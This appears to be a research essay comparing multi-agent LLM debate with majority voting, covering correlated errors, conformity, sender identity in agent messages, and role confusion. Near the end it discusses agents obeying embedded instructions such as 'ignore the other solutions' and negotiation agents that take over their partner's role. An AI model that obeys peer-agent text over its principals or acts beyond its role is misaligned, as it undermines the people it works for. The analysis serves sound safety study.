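Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 mixed teams, each with three different models, and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points before rounding. When they repeated the test with new questions, debate was 0.93 points behind. Mixed teams overturned a wrong majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But a vote over more answers from the same models corrected at least as many errors.

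Zhang and colleagues argued for mixed teams without comparing debate with voting. Ferreira and colleagues' trial made that comparison. Some weak and mid-level teams beat their best member by ten points or more by debating, but the same teams did even better by voting. Combining different models is useful, and voting is enough to get the benefit.

Debate did better than voting in only two cases, both by small margins. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate, and one type of five-agent team scored 2.8 points higher on exam questions. The 2.8-point gain could be luck, because it was the only statistically clear win for debate in the 20 comparisons Ferreira and colleagues made across team types and tasks. The result for strong teams deserves a larger test, because stronger models may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

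Debate did no better than voting on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9% after they corrected a software error that had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. Before the correction, debate had led by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23. The limit mostly hurt voting, because many separate answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, while agents in a debate could rely on peers that had finished.

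The corrected runs favour debate in one respect. The debates typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as the votes, because agents in later rounds built on their peers' answers and stopped sooner. If long reasoning is the main expense and reading is cheap, debate could give the same accuracy for less money on very hard questions. But the transcripts grew so long that by the third round, three agents with large thinking budgets had to read more than 100,000 tokens.

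The reply about training is the strongest. The martingale theorem assumes that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one, and training could teach a model to give right answers more influence. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, although votes over more answers from the trained models did even better. Other methods leave the language model unchanged. For example, ECON, described in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), trains only external networks that adjust how the model generates its answers. Choi, Ferreira, Hao, Zhang and Tran and their colleagues all tested models without special training for debate, so their trials are weak evidence about trained debaters.

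None of these trials used a current frontier model. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly leaves debate nothing to improve. That is a good reason to avoid easy benchmarks, but the trials don't show how frontier models would do on questions they often get wrong. Frontier models may differ greatly from small ones in how well they use what peers write. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups of Claude Mythos 5 combined their members' information far more successfully than groups of the other models did. The results so far support voting as the default for questions with short answers, but much less strongly for the most capable models than for small ones.

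### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would use several frontier models and thousands of questions that they get right perhaps a third to two thirds of the time. Hao and colleagues used 4,900 questions and could still only measure the difference to within about 0.6 points either way, while many of the gains that people claim for debate are one or two points.

Every model would answer the questions under four conditions: a vote over separate answers, a reflection control followed by a vote, a debate in which agents see only their peers' answers, and a debate with the full reasoning. The researchers would set the size of each group so that all four conditions cost the same at the prices users pay, counting both the tokens the models read and those they write. They would fix the number of rounds in advance, extract every answer the same way, and report how many replies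 were empty or cut off. They should then repeat the comparison with mixed teams and with trained debaters, each time using the same models for the vote and the reflection control as for the debate.

If the full debate beat both the vote and the reflection control, peers' arguments would be worth the money. If it beat only the vote, the benefit would probably come from answering again, and the agents wouldn't need to exchange messages. If it beat only the reflection control, reading peers' answers would help, but a user would still do better to spend the money on more votes. The researchers should also report results separately for questions where most of the first answers were wrong but at least one was right. On those questions, an argument could change the majority's answer, which counting votes can't do. The average over all questions could hide that gain if debate also turned correct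 answers into wrong ones.

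## Is agreement after debate independent evidence?

When three copies of a model end a debate on the same answer, their agreement may be little more evidence than one copy's answer. Copies can start with the same mistake because they had the same training, and a copy can also adopt a mistake it reads in another's answer. For example, the sum 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 comes to 246, but all three copies might write 305 for 15 × 21 without any contact and so end on 236. Or A might make that mistake alone, and B and C might adopt its total in round 1. Both cases end with three votes for 236, but they need different remedies. A different model in B's place might avoid the shared mistake, while counting the votes before B or C reads A's answer would prevent them from copying it.

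### Mistakes that models share from the start

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of over 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they picked the same option 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

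Some shared errors occur because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, and these would mislead unrelated test-takers too. Shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that replacing a panel's members with better ones may make their remaining mistakes more alike.

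*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, though counting weaker models' votes equally would also have lowered the score.

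Copies of one model share even more errors than different models do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between those of different models of similar accuracy. Groups of three different models beat groups of three copies by 2.7 points on average. On the maths test MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Chen also ran 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 of the MATH-500 problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, so no vote among them could have solved those problems.

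### How many independent voters a group is worth

The effective number of independent voters turns correlation into a head count. If n voters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the group counts as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. The correlation is 0 if one voter's being right says nothing about another's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Three voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5.

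The formula comes from the variance of the share of voters who are right. If each of n voters is right with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives that variance as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For m independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. The result stays below 1/ρ however large n is, so a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent voters.

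*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading predictions by language models, uses a simple model of how correlation affects voting. All the voters have the same chance of being right on a given question, but that chance varies between questions. The table applies this model to three voters who choose between two answers and are each right 70% of the time overall.

| Correlation | Effective voters | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
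|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 71.4% | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 70.0% | 93.7% | 71.3% |

As the correlation rises, unanimity becomes more common and is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the trading study, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made their predictions separately, but their correctness had a correlation of 0.96. They were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time instead of the 64.9% expected if they were independent. The task may explain part of the correlation. If all three models usually predict a rise, they'll be right and wrong on the same days.

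Correlation can also arise when every answer is a separate random draw. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between samples from one model to some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Two samples then have a correlation of 0.64 over the whole set, and three samples count as 1.3 independent voters. Adding samples makes the vote almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so overall accuracy stays near 50%.

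Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of question difficulty from other causes of shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%, and differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the simulated and actual majorities. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may be a poor guide to what models find hard.

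The formula uses only the correlation between pairs of voters, and Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three voters are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated. If the number of wrong voters is always odd, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions and the majority is right 75% of the time. If it is always even, the three never all fail together, but the majority is right only 25% of the time. The formula gives an effective count of three voters in both cases. On MATH-500, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate that standard statistical models predicted from the correlations.

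### What reading peers adds

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much independence copies lose by reading one another. They used three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each debate, three copies of one model answered separately and then revised for three rounds. They also ran a reflection control with the same number of revisions.

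The 2,400 questions divide equally into knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Examples are, respectively, whether bats are blind, whether a student should submit a classmate's essay, and whether to comply with a request for hate mail. 1,700 of the questions have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face term limits, can only be used to test whether the copies influence one another.

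Batra and colleagues let each reply run to 2,048 tokens. With the 512 tokens that Choi and colleagues allowed, 28–50% of Qwen's replies broke off before the final answer. Even at the higher limit, some first answers were unreadable, and scoring them as wrong would have inflated debate's gain to about three points. The accuracy and wrong-unanimity figures below therefore cover only questions with a reference answer, a fixed set of options and readable answers from every copy. The figures for effective voters cover all questions with a reference answer.

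| After three rounds | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, debate over first vote (points) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rise in wrong unanimity, debate over reflection control (points) | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Effective voters, reflection control | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Llama's overall gain could be due to chance, and it combines a rise in accuracy on safety questions, from 73.9% to 78.1%, with a fall on knowledge questions, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

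Three copies in the control counted as only 1.3 to 1.6 independent voters, even though they never read one another's answers. Shared mistakes and uneven question difficulty had therefore removed most of their independence, and debate removed almost all the rest. Reading one another's answers had a larger effect on questions where the first answers differed. In a 12-round test on 600 questions, the debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters on these questions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control.

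Unanimous wrong answers can become more common even when accuracy improves. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.2%, but 9.8% of its debates ended with all three copies giving the same wrong answer. Only 10.8% ended wrong in total, so about nine in ten errors had no dissenting vote. Debate mostly removed the two-to-one splits that might have led a user to check the answer.

When a group began split two to one and became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. When the original majority was wrong, debates among copies of Qwen and debates among copies of Llama both ended unanimously on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in the control.

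All three models are small, so these figures may not carry over to frontier models. The reference answers are also uneven in quality. Claude Opus 5 wrote 110 of the questions that have reference answers, and Batra and colleagues report no human check of those answers. Still, the drop in independence is large and appears in all three models.

### Why repeated answers win

Part of the explanation may be that a model treats every repetition of an answer as fresh evidence. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), build a theory on this idea. An agent infers an underlying concept from the question and the messages, then answers according to it. In the arithmetic example, one concept might lead to 315 for the product and another to 305. The weight of a concept after reading is proportional to

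(its weight from the question alone) × P(message 1 | concept) × … × P(message n | concept).

Suppose the question alone favours the correct concept by 10 to 1, and a message containing 305 is twice as likely under the wrong one. One such message reduces the odds to 5 to 1. Four reduce them to 10 to 16, which favours the wrong concept. This calculation gives each message full weight even if its writer copied the figure from a peer.

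Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, a round of debate becomes less likely to change the leading concept. Enough similar messages also outweigh the question in their effect on an agent's answer. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's average accuracy after debate. The first two theorems concern very large groups, so they don't establish how three copies will behave.

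They also tested the effect directly by giving models 11 answers to read and varying how many matched one randomly chosen answer. The models gave that answer more often as its share grew. A filter that kept five varied answers weakened the effect.

Majorities are often right, so following one isn't always a mistake. In Estornell and Liu's tests, debate among six copies over ten rounds beat a single copy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, and it raised GPT-3.5's arithmetic score from 53% to 88%. They didn't compare debate with a vote, which might have done as well. Their own method filters out similar and less relevant answers and has a model correct the errors in the rest. With it, GPT-3.5 scored 79% on MMLU exam questions, up from 74% with ordinary debate.

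### When a weak agent joins a strong one

Following the majority is riskier when some members are often wrong. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including for all ten groups on common-sense questions.

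| Group | Common sense, before → after (%) | Exam questions, before → after (%) | School maths, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

After debate, a group of two Llamas and one Mistral scored 43.6% on the exam questions, well below the 55.6% that a single Llama scored alone. Replacing a Llama with Mistral had already made the vote less accurate before the debate, and the debate lowered the score by another eight points. A pair of GPTs lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The last row supports debate, because two weaker models seem to have learned from a stronger one on two of the three tests.

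Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and that they most often gave up a right answer when no peer shared it. Telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce these changes. Ferreira and colleagues found more corrections than new errors across 23 models, so the pattern depends on the models and questions. Wynn and colleagues had no reflection control, so some of the changes they saw might have happened without peers.

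### Opinions that hardly move

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 political and social survey questions that have no correct answer. Some groups used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used different GPT-5.6 models, and some used models from three developers. Before each reply, the agent received an instruction to be friendly, an instruction to be hostile, or no instruction about tone.

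Tone had a large effect on how much the agents said they agreed with one another. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones. But they usually kept their original answers, even when the arguments were hostile. Qian found that an agent's last answer was the same as its first in 92.2–96.6% of cases.

A debate can leave over 90% of answers unchanged and still remove nearly all the independence in a group. Suppose three copies answer 100 questions, initially agreeing on 80 and splitting two to one on the other 20. If the dissenter then joins the majority each time, only 20 of the 300 answers change, so 93% stay the same, but the share of questions with unanimous answers rises from 80% to 100%. Qian's percentages cover all answers, including unopposed ones, whereas Batra and colleagues measured the steepest falls in independence on disputed questions.

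That can't be the whole explanation, because Qian's agents also resisted direct opposition. In one experiment, the program secretly instructed an agent to argue against its peer's central conclusion. The peer changed its answer in 7.7% of these cases, hardly more than the 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Qian suggests that agents with the same prompt and knowledge rarely have anything new to tell one another. The agents also replied to one peer at a time, which gives a majority less chance to pressure them. They were also mostly newer and larger models than the ones Batra and colleagues used.

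When an agent strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it usually changed its answer too. Agents in the all-GPT pairs changed their answers every time, and agents in the mixed pairs 55% of the time, though each set-up had only 16 to 20 such replies. Concessions like these can be real changes of position. The general level of agreement in a transcript is much weaker evidence of such changes, because an instruction about tone can raise or lower it without affecting the answers.

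### What a unanimous panel is worth

Supporters of debate can reply that debate is meant to produce agreement. If A reads B's working, finds its own mistake in 15 × 21 and corrects its total for the whole sum from 236 to 246, the group has lost some independence but gained a correct answer. A perfect debate would leave every group unanimous, so if any errors remained, all the members would share them and count as one voter. A low effective number of voters therefore means that a final vote would correct few errors, but the answer may still be right.

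This is a good reply if the agents check what they read. A mathematician who works through a colleague's proof and accepts it adds evidence, even though the two didn't reach the result separately. But a copy that repeats its peers' answer without checking it adds none. In the trial by Batra and colleagues, debate gained about one correct answer per 100 questions, so most of the new agreement can't have come from correcting a wrong majority.

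Unanimity is more informative when the panel's members haven't read one another's answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the rest, the majority was right only about 63% of the time, so a user could reasonably trust the unanimous verdicts more. But if the judges had erred independently, 99.99% of the unanimous verdicts would have been right, so multiplying their error rates together would have greatly overstated the panel's reliability.

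After a long debate, almost every group agrees, so agreement no longer separates good answers from bad ones. A user should trust a unanimous answer about as much as the system's average answer. The copies' first answers are more useful and easy for a program to save. If three copies began split two to one, their final unanimous answer should still count as disputed unless the log shows what the dissenter got wrong.

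How much trust unanimity deserves also depends on the kind of question, so it's worth testing a panel on similar questions with known answers. The format alone can matter. Chen gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. For a question like 15 × 21, a calculator's result is better evidence than another copy's agreement.

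## Who counts as sender and receiver when copies of one model talk

Voting counts A, B and C as three sources, although the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produced all their answers. Whether A sent B a message or the model sent one to itself depends on what counts as a sender. There are at least five candidates: the weights, the running instance, the role an agent plays, the program that pastes text into the next input, and the person or firm that runs the program. The choice affects practical questions, such as whose mistake 236 was and whether B should obey an instruction it finds in a message.

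### What a user of a language model is talking to

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, with one person and one chatbot. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what "I" refers to when a model says it. It could be the abstract model, the process running on the servers, the instance serving one user, or the model together with the saved state of one conversation. Shanahan thinks nobody has to choose. If a chatbot says "I am still learning", "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because the weights don't change during the conversation. But if a user complains about a remark from another conversation, the chatbot can reasonably deny having made it, and then "I" refers only to the current conversation.

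Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the reasoning. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that never changes during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. A piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive turns of one conversation, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Some products also switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the one before.

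The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. In Birch's view, the apparent partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that is too little for a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later tokens draw on. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 uses 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good answer to the complaint that the connections are thin, but the model can recompute all those numbers from the transcript and the weights, so they don't give a conversation any identity that a copy of its transcript would lack.

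In a debate, A, B and C all start from the same input, so if the program puts B's first answer into A's next request under the assistant tag, the model rebuilds the state that B's instance had, apart from rounding. On the thread view, the request continues B's conversation, even though the program calls it A. When B reads A's answer as a peer's message, A's words come after different text, so the model computes different numbers for them and only the words pass from one instance to the other.

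Beckmann and Butlin also defend two views based on personas, the characters that models adopt. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it adopt an "evil" persona even in unrelated conversations. This suggests that personas have a real basis inside the model. An individual might be a persona within one instance, or a persona that many instances of a model share. On the second view, a debate among identical copies is one individual talking to itself. Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!*, had models write group conversations in which no speaker could address itself. Every message in a debate among copies would break that rule if the speaker were the model's weights.

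Others doubt that there is anyone to identify. *You've never talked to a language model* (Schmidt, 2023) calls it a category error to think that a chatbot's user is talking to some entity. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. These are serious objections to claims about minds, but they matter less here, because tracing a message doesn't require settling whether its sender has a mind. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) recommends the framework of human-machine communication research, in which machines can count as active participants in communication as well as tools for it.

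For debates, Shanahan's position is the most useful of these, because different questions need different senders. Treating the weights as the sender explains why two copies make the same mistake, but working out what each copy could have read requires treating the instance as the sender. How much evidence three answers provide depends on how strongly the copies' errors are correlated, which neither choice of sender determines.

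### Who utters, who composes and who stands behind the words

People also pass on words that aren't their own. In the essay *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a press officer reads out a minister's statement that a speechwriter drafted, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter the author and the minister the principal.

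Suppose A writes out its working for the sum, including 305 for 15 × 21, and ends on 236. A moderator, which is another copy of the model, shortens this to "One agent gets 236, because 15 × 21 is 305." The program then places that sentence in B's user message. Here are the sender and receiver at each hop under each of the five candidates:

| Candidate | A's answer goes to the moderator | The shortened version goes to the program | The program places it in B's input |
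|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model → the same model | The model → the program | The program → the model |
| Instance | A → the moderator's instance | The moderator's instance → the program | The program → B |
| Role | A debater → the moderator | The moderator → the program | A "user" → a debater |
| Program | The program → the moderator's server | The moderator's server → the program | The program → B's server |
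| Person or firm | The operator → itself | The operator → itself | The operator → itself |

The program also carries A's answer to the moderator, but only the fourth row includes that step. In the last cell of the third row, the program has no role in the debate, so the sentence arrives under the tag for a human user. The first and last rows barely help tell messages apart, because the weights and the operator are the same throughout. A debate log therefore needs to identify at least the instance that wrote each text and the program that carried it.

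In Goffman's terms, the program is the animator of the sentence B reads. The moderator and A share the role of author, since the moderator chose the words and A made the claim that 15 × 21 is 305. The principal, the party committed to what the sentence says, is harder to identify. A was committed to 236 when it answered, but it may have corrected itself since. The moderator only reported the figure, and the operator wants a correct answer, whether or not it is 236. In a debate before a judge, A might have defended 236 only because the experimenters assigned it that side. B can therefore be reading an argument that no participant currently holds, and it can't tell this from the sentence.

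Goffman also divided hearers into those with an official place in the conversation, whether or not the speaker is addressing them, and those who merely overhear it. In round 0, A is answering whoever asked for the sum. Its input doesn't mention a moderator or B, so they are overhearers when they read the answer. From round 1 the prompt mentions other agents, and A may write partly for them. The operator reading the log is an overhearer throughout, unless the prompt mentions that someone will read it.

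One message can have several addressees. Penzo and colleagues define a turn in a group conversation by its speaker, its text and the list of people it addresses. They point out that many social media datasets record only which message a turn replies to, and so omit people the writer addressed without replying to them directly. A debate log that stored one reply link per message would also omit addressees, because A's revision in round 1 usually responds to both B and C.

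### How chat formats handle other agents

A few role tags are enough for one person, one model and its tools, but not for three debaters and a moderator. Peleg Pelc and colleagues propose a notation for describing inputs that records the source of each piece of text separately from its role. The source can be a fixed template, the state of the system or its surroundings, an earlier model response, or the result of a calculation on any of these. If B's user message combined a template, the moderator's sentence and a vote count, the notation would distinguish all three. But the notation is for people who design and document such systems, and B would still see only one user message.

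OpenAI's Model Spec describes a message format with a role and an optional recipient, which is normally a tool or function. The application always sets the role, which labels the kind of source a message came from, but the model can write the recipient and so choose where some of its messages go. The model can't tell whether there is an end user apart from the developer, and in an automated debate there often isn't one.

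Developers of agent frameworks have to fit other agents into these roles. In the Microsoft example described earlier, the peers' answers went into the solver's history with the source "user" and no names. Google's Agent Development Kit also turns another agent's message into a user message, but adds the words "For context" and the agent's name. This label takes a few extra tokens and marks the text as something other than a request from the user. The model still has to interpret the label correctly, because the message keeps the user role.

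In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, a receiving agent sees a message's type, recipient and sender before the text. Each agent's name shows which agent created it, so /root/reviewer/tester is a subagent of /root/reviewer. OpenAI tells subagents that the address on a message indicates their own identity. When the root agent creates a subagent, it can decide how much of its own context to pass on, and in OpenAI's example it passes on everything. The subagent then starts with a history that another instance produced, much like A when B's answer appears under the assistant tag.

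The developer's record is less complete than the agent's. It contains the author and recipient of each message between agents, but the text is encrypted, so a developer can see that the reviewer wrote to the root agent but not what it wrote. The record is also easy to misread because the meaning of each item's "agent" field varies. On a call to create a subagent, the field identifies the agent making the call, but on a message between agents, it identifies the recipient. Someone who always read it as the author would reverse the sender and recipient of every such message. In a separate interface for agents, OpenAI avoids this problem for the call that closes a subagent by putting the IDs of the sending and receiving agents in two fields named for those roles.

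### Sender and receiver fields in agent protocols

Software agents exchanged messages long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, completed a standard for such messages in 2002. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for agents built by different companies, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The table compares what a single message contains in FIPA's standard, Agent2Agent, and OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

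| Information in the message | FIPA | Agent2Agent | OpenAI's multi-agent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Name of the agent | Only "user" or "agent" | Name of the agent |
| Receiver | Names of one or more agents | No field | Name of the agent |
| Where replies should go | A reply-to field | No field | No field |
| What it responds to | A label for the earlier message | IDs for the conversation and the task | No field |
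| Kind of message | For example request, inform or refuse | No field | New task, message or final answer |

FIPA's reply-to field specified where replies should go, while a separate label identified the earlier message being answered. In a debate among several agents, A could send its answer to B and C but direct all replies to a moderator, and the label would show which answer each reply was about. However, FIPA required only the kind of message and allowed an agent to leave out its name to stay anonymous, so the sender field could be empty.

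Agent2Agent needs fewer fields because each exchange has two sides, a client that sends a request and a server that replies. A message from the client has the role "user", even if the client is another agent, and a message from the server has the role "agent". The two sides identify themselves through ordinary web security when they connect, not in the messages. This works while the connection is open, but a program that saves messages from several exchanges in one file has to add the names itself, or different clients will all appear as "user".

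More fields in the message record would help, but when copies of one model talk, the sender and receiver names have to refer to instances. Every message in the debate comes from the same model, so recording the model's name as the sender would not show which copy sent it.

### Whether an agent should obey another agent

The sender also matters because models give some sources more authority than others. The ranking of messages in OpenAI's Model Spec, described earlier, has no separate rank for other agents. So if the moderator adds "Recheck the multiplication", whether B has to comply depends on whether the programmer sends it as a user message or a tool message.

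OpenAI loosened this slightly in October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a clarification under which models may treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. B could then follow the moderator's advice even in a tool message, since rechecking a sum is harmless and serves the user's purpose. The changes the notes list for the August 2026 revision concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and being clear about capabilities, not messages between agents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the ranking and names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions.

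In the multi-agent mode, OpenAI adds instructions that developers can't edit or remove. They explain how to create subagents, assign tasks and read message headers, and they tell every agent that the others are equally intelligent and capable. They don't explain what a subagent should do if its parent and another agent give it conflicting instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have, covers exchanges with other agents. In the January 2026 version, a party's authority depends on its position in the conversation, not on whether it is a person. An AI agent can therefore be Claude's user or operator, and Claude should weigh its instructions accordingly. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats whatever they send back as information, not as instructions. If an agent passes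 on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. In Goffman's terms, that agent is the animator, and Claude should look for the principal, the party whose approval is being reported.

Judging text by who wrote it suits debates better than ranking it by message type. Copies A and B have no authority over each other, so if B's answer contains "ignore the other solutions", A should treat the phrase as something B wrote, wherever the program has put it. This works only if A's input shows that B wrote the phrase, and that information is missing when a template pastes peers' answers into a user message without names or quotation marks.

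### What a sender field can't show

Even if a program fills in every field correctly, the record for the shortened answer lists the moderator as the sender and B as the receiver, but doesn't show that the figure 305 came from A. The fields would be the same if C had quoted A and the moderator had taken the figure from C. A digital signature can prove that the moderator's text arrived unchanged, but not who worked out the figure.

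FIPA partly solved this by letting one message enclose another complete message with its own sender field. A moderator that forwarded A's answer this way would preserve A's name along with A's words. This works as long as nobody edits the enclosed message. Shanahan notes that people can easily edit, copy and merge transcripts, and have a different model continue the result. Even a well-meant summary loses the connection between words and their sender. If the moderator combines A's method with C's arithmetic in one sentence, no single agent is the author of what B reads.

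Matching answers don't prove that one copy took its answer from another, because copies of one model often make the same mistake independently. If copies A and C both wrongly answer 305, a log showing that neither had the other's answer in its input rules out copying. Once C has read A's answer, the text alone can't show whether C took the figure from A or made the same mistake independently.

A program can reduce the problem by inserting quotations itself, with the number of the original message, instead of letting a model retype them. For paraphrases, it can at least list every message in the writer's input. A claim may then come from any message on that list or from the writer's own reasoning. The list is short when each agent reads only one or two others. In an ordinary debate among three copies, it includes everyone's first answer as soon as round 1 begins.

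## How well models tell who is speaking and to whom

A copy in a debate must identify speakers from the text in its input, whereas an observer can look up the sender of each message in a log. To follow the debate, the copy has to keep to its own role and identify which answer is its own and which remarks are addressed to it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities outside debates, in sales negotiations, on isolated texts and in conversations between people.

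### Agents that take over their partner's role

When two agents talk for long enough, one of them may start to speak as if it were the other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over a hotel room, a car or an industrial order. Each agent had its own instructions, goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations and over 2,500 conversations.

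In one of them, the hotel's agent offered a room with late checkout for $160 a night. The customer's agent replied, "I've saved that offer for you" and asked if it could help with anything else, as a receptionist would. In another, a buyer's agent running on OpenAI's o3 wanted battery cells, but the seller's catalogue had no details of them. The buyer's agent then wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

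The rate of echoing depended heavily on the model. It was around 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 10% for GPT-5 in each kind of negotiation. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of industrial orders. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and other models 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

These rates depend on the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. On another sample, it found echoing in 28%, while three other judge models found it in 38–46%. The true rates may be higher, but the large differences between the tested models are unlikely to come from the judge alone.

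Echoing began after seven or eight turns on average and didn't stop the agents from closing a deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal. A developer who checks only whether the agents finish the task would miss it.

A human partner normally prevents this. If a model playing a hotel customer began to talk like the receptionist, a human receptionist would be puzzled and say so, and that reply would remind the model of its role. Another agent may play along. In one car sale, the buyer's agent offered to include a backup camera for a total of $35,000, as if it were the dealer, and the dealer's agent accepted and started the paperwork. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this may be because models saw more of the seller's side in training.

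Telling agents to represent only their own side did little for the models that echoed most, and reminding them of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly. Requiring each reply to have one field for the agent's role and another for its message worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. The program passed only the message to the agent's partner, so the benefit came from making the agent state its role. The test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Because it left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most, the 9% isn't comparable with the overall rates.

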